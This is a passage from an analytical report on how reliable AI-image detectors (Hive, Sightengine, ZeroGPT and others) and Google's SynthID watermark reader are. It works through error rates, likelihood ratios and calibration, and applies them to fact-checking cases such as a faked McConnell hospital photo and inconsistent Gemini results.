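Sightengine and Hive never flagged an authentic image, but they missed more of the 15 heavily altered images than the other detectors did. Sightengine missed ten, and Hive missed four or six. A flag from Sightengine is therefore fairly strong evidence of alteration, but a pass is very weak evidence of authenticity. Sightengine passed all the authentic images and two thirds of the altered ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. An editor who began with even odds would still put the chance of alteration at 40 per cent after a Sightengine pass, compared with about 8 per cent after a pass from ZeroGPT, which missed only one altered image.

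Part of this trade-off comes from the threshold. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested Hive and Sightengine at a 50 per cent threshold on 100 images chosen to be difficult. Neither flagged any of the 21 authentic pictures, but Hive caught only 30 per cent of the 79 fakes and Sightengine 25 per cent. Yet across every possible pair of one fake and one authentic picture, Hive gave the fake the higher score about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for Sightengine. A lower threshold would therefore have helped Hive catch many more of these fakes, though probably with some false alarms, and would have helped Sightengine less.

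Another part comes from what the detectors are designed to flag. David Lissmyr, the founder of Sightengine, told NewsGuard that the company's base model is meant to flag fully AI-generated or heavily edited images, and that it has more advanced models for lighter edits. NewsGuard, however, defined "significantly edited" by how much the edit changed the image's meaning, and a small edit can change it a lot.

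Other testers have found the same weakness with edited photographs. *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025) reports that Hive detected 55 of 100 AI-edited images, and that some of its scores were close to zero. In *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, Thompson described more than 1,000 scans that The New York Times ran in early 2026 with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. One scanned image was a picture of an arrested woman that the White House had altered and posted, and most of the detectors rated it as real.

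*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 research detectors and general AI models, but no commercial detectors, on 20 pairs of photographs, each an original and an AI-edited version. For 17 of the pairs, most of the systems accepted both versions as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles to show that a fire hazard was gone, and none of the systems correctly told the versions apart.

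Light edits raise the opposite problem, because ScamAI, ZeroGPT and AI or Not flagged between 80 and 93 per cent of images that AI had only brightened and blurred. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, defended such results, saying that the company classifies a real image as AI-manipulated if its model detects an AI filter. The flags are correct under that definition, but they hardly help a reader tell a deceptive edit from a harmless one. AI or Not flagged 15 heavily altered images and 13 lightly enhanced ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.15 for edits that change an image's meaning over cosmetic ones. ScamAI flagged more of the cosmetic edits than of the deceptive ones.

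### Disagreement between the tools

The five detectors gave differing results on 35 of the 45 images. For example, when NewsGuard used AI to write "No Kings" on a photograph of an Iranian missile, three detectors flagged the picture and two did not.

The totals show that the detectors disagreed on between six and ten of the authentic images and at least 25 of the 30 edited ones. Hive and Sightengine passed every authentic image, so any flag on one was a disagreement. ScamAI flagged six, and the ten false positives across all the detectors could have fallen on at most ten different images.

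Someone who wanted to discredit one of these authentic photographs thus had a good chance of finding a detector that would flag it. Running all five would have produced at least one flag for between 40 and 67 per cent of the photographs, and for every heavily altered image, because AI or Not flagged all of those. A flag from at least one of the five therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 2.5, which makes it even weaker evidence than in the earlier calculation with ten invented detectors.

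A fact-checker can instead require two detectors to agree. Ali tested this rule with four detectors and a watermark reader on 200 AI-generated images from X and 200 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014. At least one of the five tools flagged 98 per cent of the AI images and 28 per cent of the photographs, so a flag was 3.5 times as likely for an AI image as for a photograph. At least two tools flagged 91.5 per cent of the AI images and 2 per cent of the photographs, which raised that ratio to about 46.

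This is a large improvement, but Hive alone detected 84 per cent of the same AI images with no false positives, so agreement between weaker tools may add little to a good one. The AI images in the test were also wholly generated. Detectors miss many edited photographs, so requiring two flags would let more of those fakes through. NewsGuard's totals are consistent with anywhere from zero to four authentic images receiving two or more flags, so we can't tell from them how well the rule would have worked on its war images.

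### The vendors' explanations

Three companies explained to NewsGuard why their tools might flag authentic images. Ng said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and that ScamAI could tune its models for particular uses. AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, said that low image quality can sometimes affect the result. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, pointed to resizing and compression, and to unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, which are common in photographs from conflict zones.

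Independent evidence supports what the companies said about compression. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined 106 errors that a combination of five other detectors made on 2,000 images. The misclassified images were more heavily compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36 for the rest. Contrast, sharpness and the number of pixels made no detectable difference. The errors include missed fakes as well as false positives, so they are only an indirect test of the companies' claim.

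By contrast, Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023) found that the authentic photographs the tool wrongly flagged were generally sharp, detailed and high in resolution. The company has since updated its detector, and both kinds of picture may cause false positives. NewsGuard could have checked this by comparing the size and compression of the flagged and unflagged images, but its report doesn't do so.

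If Baroud is right, detectors have a higher false-positive rate on war photographs than on clean, well-lit pictures, so editors should give less weight to flags on war photographs. Baroud advised journalists to combine detector results with other checks, such as running reverse image searches and looking into a picture's publication history.

### Larger tests of the same detectors

Fifteen scenes from one conflict are a small sample, and paid versions of the tools might have performed differently. NewsGuard also has a stake in the subject, because it sells human assessments of news sources and its report concludes that human verification could be important in classifying images. According to iAfrica, NewsGuard uses Hive for its own initial assessments, though never as the only tool. These are good reasons to compare NewsGuard's counts with those from other testers, though they don't make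 the counts wrong.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison. It tested nine commercial tools on political images that had circulated on social media, including authentic images that people had accused of being fake, where a false positive does most harm. The paper reports percentages and is inconsistent about which errors one of them describes, but the figures fit 200 fakes and 32 authentic images. Hive detected 81.5 per cent of the fakes and AI or Not 88 per cent, and each wrongly flagged one authentic image. The likelihood ratios are about 26 and 28, though each depends on that single false positive. The fakes also include memes and simple edits made without AI, which an AI detector could reasonably not flag.

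*SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used far more authentic images, but these were notices, receipts, screenshots and similar material instead of news photographs. The table compares false positives across the tests.

| Test | Authentic images | Hive | Sightengine | AI or Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blachez and colleagues | 15 war images | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues | 32 political images | 1 | not tested | 1 |
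| Deshmukh and colleagues | 21 selfies, portraits and casual photographs | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Ali | 200 Flickr photographs | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | 450 documents and screenshots | 4 | 25 | 30 |

A run of 15 images without an error is weak evidence that a detector rarely makes mistakes. Sightengine wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the authentic images in Yang and colleagues' test, and a detector with that error rate has a 42 per cent chance of passing 15 authentic images in a row. In the same test, AI or Not had a false-positive rate of 6.7 per cent, the same as in NewsGuard's test, but it detected only 54 per cent of the AI-generated documents, whereas it had caught all 15 of NewsGuard's heavily altered photographs. Its likelihood ratio on Yang and colleagues' material was therefore about 8.

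Detecting fakes is harder in video than in still images. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that Hive detected only 48 of 141 fake political videos and wrongly flagged 3 of 32 authentic ones. An average flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of less than 4, so the ratio of 31 allowed for the café video looks generous, even for such a high score.

None of the larger tests included ScamAI or ZeroGPT. ScamAI's false-positive rate of 40 per cent comes from only 15 images, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be from 16 to 68 per cent. Hive has the most evidence in its favour, with 5 false positives on 718 authentic images across the five tests. But only 47 of those were war or political images, and Hive flagged one of them. That result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 11 per cent on such images.

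## Laboratory tests on new generators and degraded copies

A published error rate applies to the files in one test, and the picture an editor is checking may differ from all of them. It may come from a generator released after the test, or be a screenshot of a recompressed copy. If it is a real photograph, the phone that took it may have processed it with AI. Researchers have studied each of these differences in the laboratory, nearly always with research detectors, programs that academic groups publish with their code. The results help explain why error rates change, but they are not error rates for commercial products such as Hive and Sightengine, which appear in only one of the tests below.

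### Twenty detectors and ten generators

Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, ran twenty research detectors on images from ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. For each pairing of detector and generator, they used 100 authentic and 100 generated images, all cropped to the same size so that detectors could not use resolution as a clue. They kept each detector's own threshold. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of authentic images that pass, on which guessing scores 50 per cent.

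The paper's headline result is that the accuracy of the best available detector fell from 99.5 per cent on 2022 generators to 76 per cent on 2026 generators. Its results table does not support this. The only 76 in the table is the detector D3's score on a modified version of FLUX.2, a generator from 2025. Another detector, FerretNet, scored 98.5 per cent on the same generator, and 98 and 99.5 per cent on the two from 2026. For every generator, at least one detector reached 95 per cent. The 99.5 per cent for 2022 generators belongs to PROBE, which was published in 2026 and so was not available in 2022.

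The table does show that a detector can be excellent on one generator and useless on another. These are the balanced accuracies, in per cent, of five detectors on five of the generators:

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | FLUX.2 (2025) | HiDream-O1 (2026) | GPT Image-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | 99.5 | 66 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 54 |
| OmniAID | 98 | 91.5 | 72 | 90.5 | 50.5 |
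| SICA | 95.5 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 70 |
| D3 | 81 | 82.5 | 93 | 91.5 | 84 |
| FerretNet | 50.5 | 49 | 87 | 98 | 99.5 |

Images from newer generators were not always harder to detect. Median accuracy across the twenty detectors was about 50 per cent on the oldest generator and about 60 per cent on GPT Image-2. But an editor with an anonymous picture does not know which generator made it, if any did, and so cannot tell which accuracy applies.

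All ten research detectors that Yu and colleagues tested did worse on images that had circulated online than on eight older collections. The detector with the best record fell from 95 to 61 per cent balanced accuracy. On the 600 circulating AI images and 638 photographs, the ten detected an average of 27.6 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 11.6 per cent of the photographs, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4.

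Hashmi and colleagues also altered images slightly to mislead each detector, after which no detector was more than 1.75 per cent accurate. These attacks were deliberate and used full access to the detector, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary errors. But they worked on authentic images as well as fakes, so a skilled person could alter a copy of a real photograph to make a detector flag it as AI-generated, then circulate that copy.

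### A limit on certified fakes

A second experiment in the same paper used 1,000 authentic images and 1,000 from six generators whose images were not in the detectors' training data. At the detectors' own thresholds, accuracy ranged from 37 to 93 per cent. Seven of the twenty detectors labelled almost every image authentic, including FerretNet, which identified 40 of the 1,000 fakes.

Accuracy was a poor guide to how strong a flag was as evidence. OmniAID, the most accurate detector, caught 917 fakes and wrongly flagged 52 authentic images, for a likelihood ratio of about 18. DEAR caught only 417 fakes but wrongly flagged 7 authentic images, for a ratio of about 60.

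The researchers then reset every threshold so that at most 1 per cent of fakes could pass as authentic. They call such a pass a false positive, but this report calls it a missed fake. Under this limit, most detectors, including OmniAID, could pass almost none of the authentic images. At its original threshold, OmniAID had passed 83 of the 1,000 fakes, many with scores similar to those of real photographs. A threshold strict enough to stop all but ten of the fakes therefore also stopped nearly all the photographs. A newsroom that wants to use a pass as proof of authenticity faces this problem even with a detector that is 93 per cent accurate.

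### Whether a known generator could reproduce the image

As an alternative, Hashmi and colleagues test whether a known generator can reproduce an image. With a caption of the image as the prompt, the software runs the generator backwards to find random noise that would produce a similar image. It then runs the generator forwards from that noise and compares the result with the original in pixels, structure, appearance and content to produce a single score. Closer copies get lower scores. Generated images tend to score lower than photographs because a generator can usually copy AI output more closely.

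For each generator, the researchers set a threshold that only 1 per cent of its own images exceed. If an image exceeds the threshold of every generator tested, the method certifies it as authentic. Otherwise the method gives no verdict and returns the copy. The paper calls such an image plausibly deniable, since someone could claim that AI made it and present the copy as evidence.

Such a copy of an authentic photograph is weaker support than it looks. Because the software started from the photograph, the copy shows that the generator can represent the scene, but not that anyone could have produced that exact picture without the photograph.

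To see how many online images are open to this kind of denial, the team collected 3,000 from Reddit. The paper reports that 1,116 of them resist reproduction by a 2022 generator, but only 55 to 79 resist 2024 generators. However, the team tried to reproduce the images with only one generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 2024, and applied the thresholds of five generators to that single set of scores. The fall from 1,116 therefore shows how much stricter the newer thresholds are. The only direct result is that 61 images exceeded Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's own threshold. The team's search terms also included AI art and memes, and nobody established which images were authentic.

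If authentic photographs exceed the threshold at the same rate as the whole collection, about 2 per cent, and up to 1 per cent of generated images do too, a certificate would be only about twice as likely for an authentic image as for a generated one. A refusal to certify would be almost worthless as evidence, because about 98 per cent of authentic images and 99 per cent of generated ones would be refused. The true rate for authentic photographs may be higher, but the paper does not report what share of them its method certifies in its main test. A certificate also covers only generators that the tester can run backwards, which excludes closed commercial systems.

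### Calibration error on unfamiliar generators

An unfamiliar generator also makes a detector's percentages less trustworthy. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the scores and the frequencies they are supposed to represent. They sort the files by score, divide them into bins, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its files that are synthetic:

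ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ ÷ N) × |sᵢ − fᵢ|

N is the total number of files, nᵢ is the number in bin i, sᵢ is their average score, and fᵢ is the share that is synthetic. Biswas used 15 bins of equal size. If the files in one bin have an average score of 0.9 but only 60 per cent of them are synthetic, the gap is 0.3, and that bin adds 0.3 ÷ 15, or 0.02, to the error. A perfectly calibrated detector has an error of zero.

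Biswas measured this error for three research detectors trained on face swaps, across 61 detector-generator pairs. He compared it with each detector's competence, meaning the chance that it scores a random fake above a random authentic frame, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error rose as competence fell, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.98. The table shows one detector, Xception, on four generators.

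| Generator | Competence | Error of the raw score | Error after calibration on familiar generators | Error after calibration on this generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| DDIM | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| DiT | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| PixArt | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

When a detector becomes less accurate, its scores remain far too confident. About 83 per cent of the test frames were fake. The detector could barely rank the PixArt frames, so each score bin probably contained roughly 83 per cent fakes. An average gap of 0.58 between the scores and the actual share of fakes then implies typical scores of around 0.25 for frames that were mostly fake. A user would have read those scores as fairly good evidence that the frames were authentic.

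Labelled examples from the right generator, used in the last column, correct only the percentages. If a detector cannot separate real from fake, calibration reduces the error by giving nearly every file a score equal to the base rate. That score is accurate on average, but its likelihood ratio for any particular file is about 1. An editor has no labelled examples from the right generator, so the column for familiar generators is the realistic one.

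Scores become somewhat less extreme on unfamiliar generators. In Biswas's tests, this shift across a batch of files identified the generators with high calibration error almost perfectly, without labels. A platform that receives many files from one source could use this shift as a warning, but it doesn't help with a single picture.

The way researchers calculate the error also affects the result. Biswas had to correct an earlier version of the paper because many files had identical scores, and the software assigned those files to bins in the order they appeared in the data. The authentic and fake files were listed separately, so most bins contained only one kind. In one case, this raised the calculated error from its true value of 0.008 to 0.268.

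### Different copies, different scores

Even with a familiar generator, a detector's result depends on which copy of a picture someone uploads. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* collected 9,646 copies of 162 viral images, 87 of them real and 75 fake. For a larger laboratory set, software made 124 copies of each of 1,100 images by cropping, resizing and compressing in up to five successive rounds. With each round, the scores of real and fake images overlapped more. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of six research detectors, in per cent, for different ways of choosing a copy.

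| Copies used | Laboratory set | Viral images |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 70.7 | 63.4 |
| The largest | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| The oldest found online | not tested | 67.3 |
| All, with scores averaged | 73.2 | 63.0 |
| All, calibrated by quality | 81.6 | 70.3 |

The largest copy of an image may be a badly compressed version that someone enlarged. For the viral images, the oldest copy found was a better one to test, although earlier copies may have disappeared from the web.

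The calibration by quality described earlier turns each copy's score into a likelihood ratio. The method then multiplies these ratios. Poor copies have little influence because their ratios are close to 1. The paper acknowledges that multiplying them treats the copies as independent evidence when they are not.

The improvement is real but limited. If both kinds of error were equally common, a balanced accuracy of 70.3 per cent would give a flag a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. One of the six detectors also did slightly worse on the viral images with this calibration than when calibrated on a random copy.

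Screenshots also complicate detection because they include captions and buttons. Yu and colleagues compared 126 AI images as they appeared in posts or collages with versions cropped to the picture alone. Cropping raised the detection rate of the ten research detectors by an average of 5 percentage points, with one rising from 12 to 35 per cent. It lowered the rate for general-purpose AI models such as Gemini and GPT by 13 points, because some of their success had come from captions and visible watermarks outside the picture.

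Compression affects some detectors much more than others. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-heavy images from GPT Image-2, and JPEG compression harmed the best detector more than the other kinds of processing tested. All the generated images were PNG files, while some of the authentic ones were JPEGs, so the detector's original success may have come partly from recognising compression. By contrast, *HEDGE* (2026), a combination of several research models, averaged 98.3 per cent balanced accuracy on five standard collections and 97.8 per cent after JPEG compression, although one of those collections shares sources with its training data.

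*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports how accurate commercial detectors were on images altered by blurring, an added spot of light or JPEG compression. Hive's accuracy stayed at or above 88 per cent and Sightengine's at or above 69 per cent. Sightengine detected only 41 per cent of the blurred fakes, but its other figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of the blurred authentic images. It also produced few false alarms and many misses in NewsGuard's test.

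### Setting a threshold from authentic images alone

A developer can limit false positives without collecting any fakes. The research detector in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, whose threshold served as an example earlier, uses a method that works for any chosen limit:

1. Score authentic images that played no part in training, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
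2. Add 1 to the number of images, multiply by 1 minus the false-positive limit, and round up. With 5,000 images and a limit of 5 per cent, 5,001 × 0.95 is 4,750.95, which gives 4,751.
3. Use the score at that position as the threshold, and flag only files that score higher.

If a new authentic photograph is of the same kind as the 5,000, it is equally likely to land in any position when all 5,001 are ranked by score. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top 250, and the chance of that is 250 ÷ 5,001, or just under 5 per cent. This reasoning holds however the detector works, but the formula needs at least 19 authentic photographs to give a usable threshold for a 5 per cent limit, and at least 99 for a 1 per cent limit. Meeting the limit also doesn't guarantee a good detection rate, since a useless program that assigned scores at random would meet the 5 per cent limit too.

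The required condition, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that future authentic images do not differ systematically from the ones used to set the threshold. In the paper's own tests, the false-positive rate varied with the source of the images. The paper set the threshold on a mixture of three photo collections and then measured false positives on each separately. The rate was 2.15 per cent on LSUN, 3.96 per cent on MS COCO and 7.9 per cent on ImageNet. The average is 4.7 per cent, so the limit held for the mixture, but ImageNet pictures were wrongly flagged nearly four times as often as LSUN pictures. On Open Images, which was not in the mixture, the rate was 9.05 per cent.

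If a detector catches 80 per cent of fakes and its false-positive rate rises from 5 to 9 per cent, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 16 to about 9. News photographs from a war could differ from a developer's collection much more than these collections differ from one another.

### Photographs that phones compute

Phone photographs probably differ in this way. A modern phone combines several exposures and uses AI to remove noise and blur. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, argues that detectors do not cope with photographs made this way. In its small test, most research detectors were less accurate on iPhone images.

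von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tested the idea on a larger scale, with twelve research detectors and 9,115 phone photographs from the web. They counted an image as real if a camera had captured a physical scene, whatever processing the phone applied. For each detector they set the threshold where false positives and misses were equally common, first on a collection of images from an older type of generator and then on a modern collection from 2026. A detector called UnivFD flagged 0.2 per cent of the phone photographs at the first threshold and 39.1 per cent at the second. The first looks much safer, but at that threshold UnivFD detected almost none of the modern fakes. When von Stryk and Keuper limited false positives to 5 per cent on the modern collection, no detector caught more than 13.5 per cent of the fakes, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 2.7 at best.

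They also compared phones that use heavy AI processing with phones that use none. Heavy processing came with more false positives for two detectors, fewer for four, and no clear difference for the other six. This contradicts the prediction of the position paper, which Keuper also co-wrote. But the phones were old, so the question remains open for current ones. The test photographs came from a pool in which only 212 of about 676,000 images with a known phone model were from models released in 2021 or later.

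Newer phones may also add detail the lens never captured. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes cameras that use generative AI for digital zoom and night photography. Most of the invented detail so far is harmless, such as sharper edges and textures, but the paper warns that some of it can change the meaning of a picture. For example, a phone might photograph a real car from far away and invent part of its number plate. A detector's flag on that photograph would mislead people about whether the car was there, but it would be a useful warning to anyone relying on the plate.

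## Google's SynthID: when fact-checkers rely on a watermark reader

Unlike a classifier, a watermark reader looks for a signal that the generator's maker added on purpose. Fact-checkers now often use the reader for SynthID, an invisible watermark. Google DeepMind (2023) warned when it launched SynthID that the watermark was not foolproof against extreme manipulation. PPC Land reports that by May 2026 more than 100 billion images and videos carried the watermark, and people had checked for it 50 million times through Gemini, Google's chatbot.

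### How the reader decides

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of neural networks. After a generator finishes a picture, an encoder slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that depends on the picture's content. A decoder later scores any file for the presence of such a pattern. The developers train both networks on cropped, compressed or recoloured pictures so that the decoder can find the pattern in damaged copies too. The pattern also holds a short code that can distinguish one company's output from another's.

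The detector still needs a threshold to turn its score into an answer. Gowal and colleagues set it by ranking a file's score against the scores of unmarked images. A developer can set a classifier's threshold in a similar way, using only authentic images, and the limit on false positives depends on the same condition in both cases. Gowal and colleagues also rank the score against those of marked images, which limits how often the detector misses a watermark. The software can return no verdict when the two rankings are inconclusive.

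### What a positive and a negative are worth

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID available to partner companies, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration, with the false-positive rate set at 0.1 per cent. The decoder found 99.98 per cent of the watermarks when the strength of the alterations varied at random, and 99.72 per cent when every alteration was at maximum strength. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, meaning that a watermarked image is that many times as likely to test positive as an unmarked one.

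These are Google's own figures, and the public reader may use a different threshold. Outsiders would struggle to check the false positive rate through Gemini, because Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* sets a limit of about ten image checks a day. One account would need about 100 days to test 1,000 authentic photographs, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce an average of one false positive.

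The ratio of 1,000 is for the question of whether a file carries the mark. A fact-checker usually wants to know whether AI made the file, and many generators add no mark. If m is the share of AI-generated files that carry one, the likelihood ratios become

positive: (0.9998m + 0.001(1 − m)) ÷ 0.001

negative: (0.0002m + 0.999(1 − m)) ÷ 0.999

The ratio for a negative is almost exactly 1 − m. The table assumes for now that no authentic photograph carries a mark.

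| Share of AI-generated files with a mark | Likelihood ratio of a positive | Likelihood ratio of a negative | Chance that a file is AI-generated after a negative, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 100 | 0.9 | 47 per cent |
| 50 per cent | about 500 | 0.5 | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | about 900 | 0.1 | 9 per cent |

A positive is strong evidence in every row of the table. If half of all fakes carry the watermark, a positive raises the probability that a file is AI-generated from 1 per cent to 83 per cent. A flag from the invented classifier, which has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, raises it to 32 per cent. A negative is weak evidence unless nearly all generators use the watermark, however good the decoder is.

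The share of fakes with a SynthID mark has probably been rising. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as partners. But Meta uses its own watermark, and pictures made with OpenAI's tools before the change have no SynthID mark, as the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, points out.

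The share also depends on which watermark reader someone uses. Gemini recognises only watermarks from Google's own tools, and OpenAI runs a separate reader for its output. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a standalone SynthID Detector to everyone. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the detector as covering partners' tools too. *Google opens SynthID detector* (The News International, 2026) lists the partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Apple's models will follow "soon".

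### The McConnell hospital picture

The US senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 and then largely disappeared from public view. In July, a picture that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it and identified it as a fake. TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* notes that the watermark had survived screenshots and reposting, which make classifiers unreliable.

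*FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) describes how the fact-checking site Lead Stories ran a copy of the picture from X through OpenAI's watermark reader. The reader found a SynthID watermark, which is Google's technology, and attributed the image to OpenAI's tools. Anyone who had asked Gemini about the same picture should have received a negative result, because Gemini does not recognise OpenAI's marks.

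Payne also searched two news sites and found no credible report that McConnell was on life support. The lack of reports is useful corroboration because a genuine photograph of a senator in that condition would have been major news. Payne's list of visual flaws, including waxy skin and a blurry hand, is weaker evidence because viewers had taken similar features as signs of AI in the authentic café video of Netanyahu.

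A watermark reader would have been much less useful in settling a dispute over another picture a few days later. On 12 July, McConnell's office released a photograph of him with his wife, Elaine Chao, in a rehabilitation facility, and X users called it AI-generated or old. Even if no SynthID reader had detected a watermark, the picture could still have come from a generator that doesn't add one. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, therefore relied on several forensic specialists, who found no evidence of AI generation, and on a search that found no earlier copy online.

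People also shared a supposed close-up of a newspaper in the photograph, citing its garbled text as proof that the photograph was AI-generated. Sarah Thompson of Lead Stories (2026) found in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear* that the close-up itself was AI-generated. The newspaper in the real photograph was blurred, but its layout matched that day's sports section of The Washington Post. A watermark in the close-up would have been accurate evidence of how the close-up was made, but would not have been evidence about the photograph.

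### Lost and forged watermarks

A wrong or misleading SynthID result can come from the watermark, from the chatbot that reports it, or from confusion over what counts as an edit. The watermark can disappear. The EBU saw Google's reader fail to detect it in a photograph of a screen displaying a Google AI image, and notes that people have published tools they say remove it. Such losses make a negative result even weaker evidence than the table suggests, but they do not create false positives.

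Gowal and colleagues consider an attacker who creates a false positive by adding the mark to an authentic picture, either to make it look AI-generated or to blame a company's tool for an incriminating one. They make the pattern depend on the picture so that an attacker can't simply copy it from one file to another. They also suggest keeping fingerprints of the images a generator has produced and requiring both the right code and a matching fingerprint. They measured their low false-positive rate on ordinary photographs, so it does not show how often a determined forger would succeed.

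### Errors from the chatbot

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes how its journalists uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy and Noem's version to Gemini and asked it to check for SynthID. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified both the White House picture and the cropped copy, and The Intercept published that finding.

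Google could not reproduce the result and asked the journalists to try again. When they did, Gemini did not mention SynthID. It called the crying picture an authentic photograph and described Levy Armstrong as "stoic". In another test less than an hour later, Gemini reported that SynthID had found the image was not made with Google's AI. Google never explained the discrepancy.

A decoder should give the same file the same score every time, unless someone changes the software in between. Contradictory answers within a few hours therefore suggest a problem with the chatbot more than with the watermark. The wording of the original answer also suggests this. Gemini wrote that technical markers indicated the use of Google's AI "to alter the subject's appearance", but a watermark does not record what an edit changed, so that part of the answer may have come from Gemini's own comparison of the pictures.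 Google had said in its announcement of the feature, quoted by Gizmodo, that Gemini would check for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning".

The conclusion that someone had doctored the picture did not depend on Gemini. Noem's version showed a different face, Levy Armstrong's lawyer had been at the scene and said she was not crying, and the White House openly called the picture a meme. Gemini's contradictory answers leave doubt only about which tool was used to alter it.

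Schenk, in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, describes a cleaner test. After Gemini had contradicted itself about a video in July 2026, Lead Stories made a picture of a robot with Gemini, photographed a person with a phone, and produced a short video of each. In each of four chats, the testers uploaded one authentic file and one AI-generated file, varying the order, and asked about the watermark after each upload. Gemini always gave the same answer for the second file as for the first. Colleagues saw the same pattern with other files, even when one was a picture and the other a video.

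A positive result for any later file in a chat was therefore just as likely whether or not the file carried a watermark, a likelihood ratio of 1. The answer changed with the order of the files, so the watermark itself was not at fault. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Lead Stories' own tests appeared to confirm this. A newsroom that published a result from a long chat before then has reason to rerun the check. This fault does not affect the McConnell finding, because OpenAI's reader is a separate website with no chatbot.

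Even rare chatbot errors would make a positive watermark reading much weaker evidence. If half of all fakes carry a mark and Gemini reports a positive in 1 per cent of checks regardless of the file, the likelihood ratio of a positive falls from about 500 to about 46, close to that of the invented classifier.

### Real photographs "made or edited" with AI

Two weeks after the standalone detector opened to the public, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

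False readings are one possible cause, but at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a tester would expect five only after checking about 5,000 authentic images. If Full Fact checked far fewer, either the reader is wrong more often on such photographs than it was in Google's tests, or some of the images really did carry a watermark.

A denial can be honest even when the watermark is genuine. According to Google's help page, a positive result means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of a file. A politician may not know that a photographer or an aide used an AI tool to brighten a face or remove a lamp post. Google's update does not by itself show what caused the flags, because a new threshold, a repaired interface or a different rule for small edits could each have stopped them.

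SynthID's reader may not detect very small edits. Google lists "Likely too small an edit" as one reason for an unclear result. But Google's help page gives no minimum size for a detectable edit, so a positive result can mean anything from a minor retouch to an invented scene.

AI touch-ups of honest photographs matter more than the decoder's errors. Suppose half of all deceptive pictures carry a mark, and so do 2 per cent of honest photographs because they were touched up with AI. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of about 24, instead of 500, as evidence of deception. If 10 per cent of honest photographs were touched up this way, the ratio is about 5.

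For a politician's own photograph of a constituency visit, a 1 per cent prior probability of deception seems reasonable. A ratio of 24 raises it to only 19 per cent. The same ratio is more persuasive for a viral picture from an unknown account. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Not all of those checks are of pictures, so this is only a rough guide, but the same ratio would raise a prior of 25 per cent to 89 per cent.

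Someone could also exploit this deliberately to discredit a real photograph, by making a trivial edit with a tool that adds the watermark and then circulating the edited copy. Defences against forgery would not help because the watermark would be genuine, but finding the earlier, unmarked version would.

### How fact-checkers word a finding

Snopes (2026) does not recommend SynthID as a sole source, but it told its members in August that the tool appears in practically all its stories debunking fake images because it is convenient. The wording of published fact-checks fits the evidence better in some cases than in others, even within one organisation.

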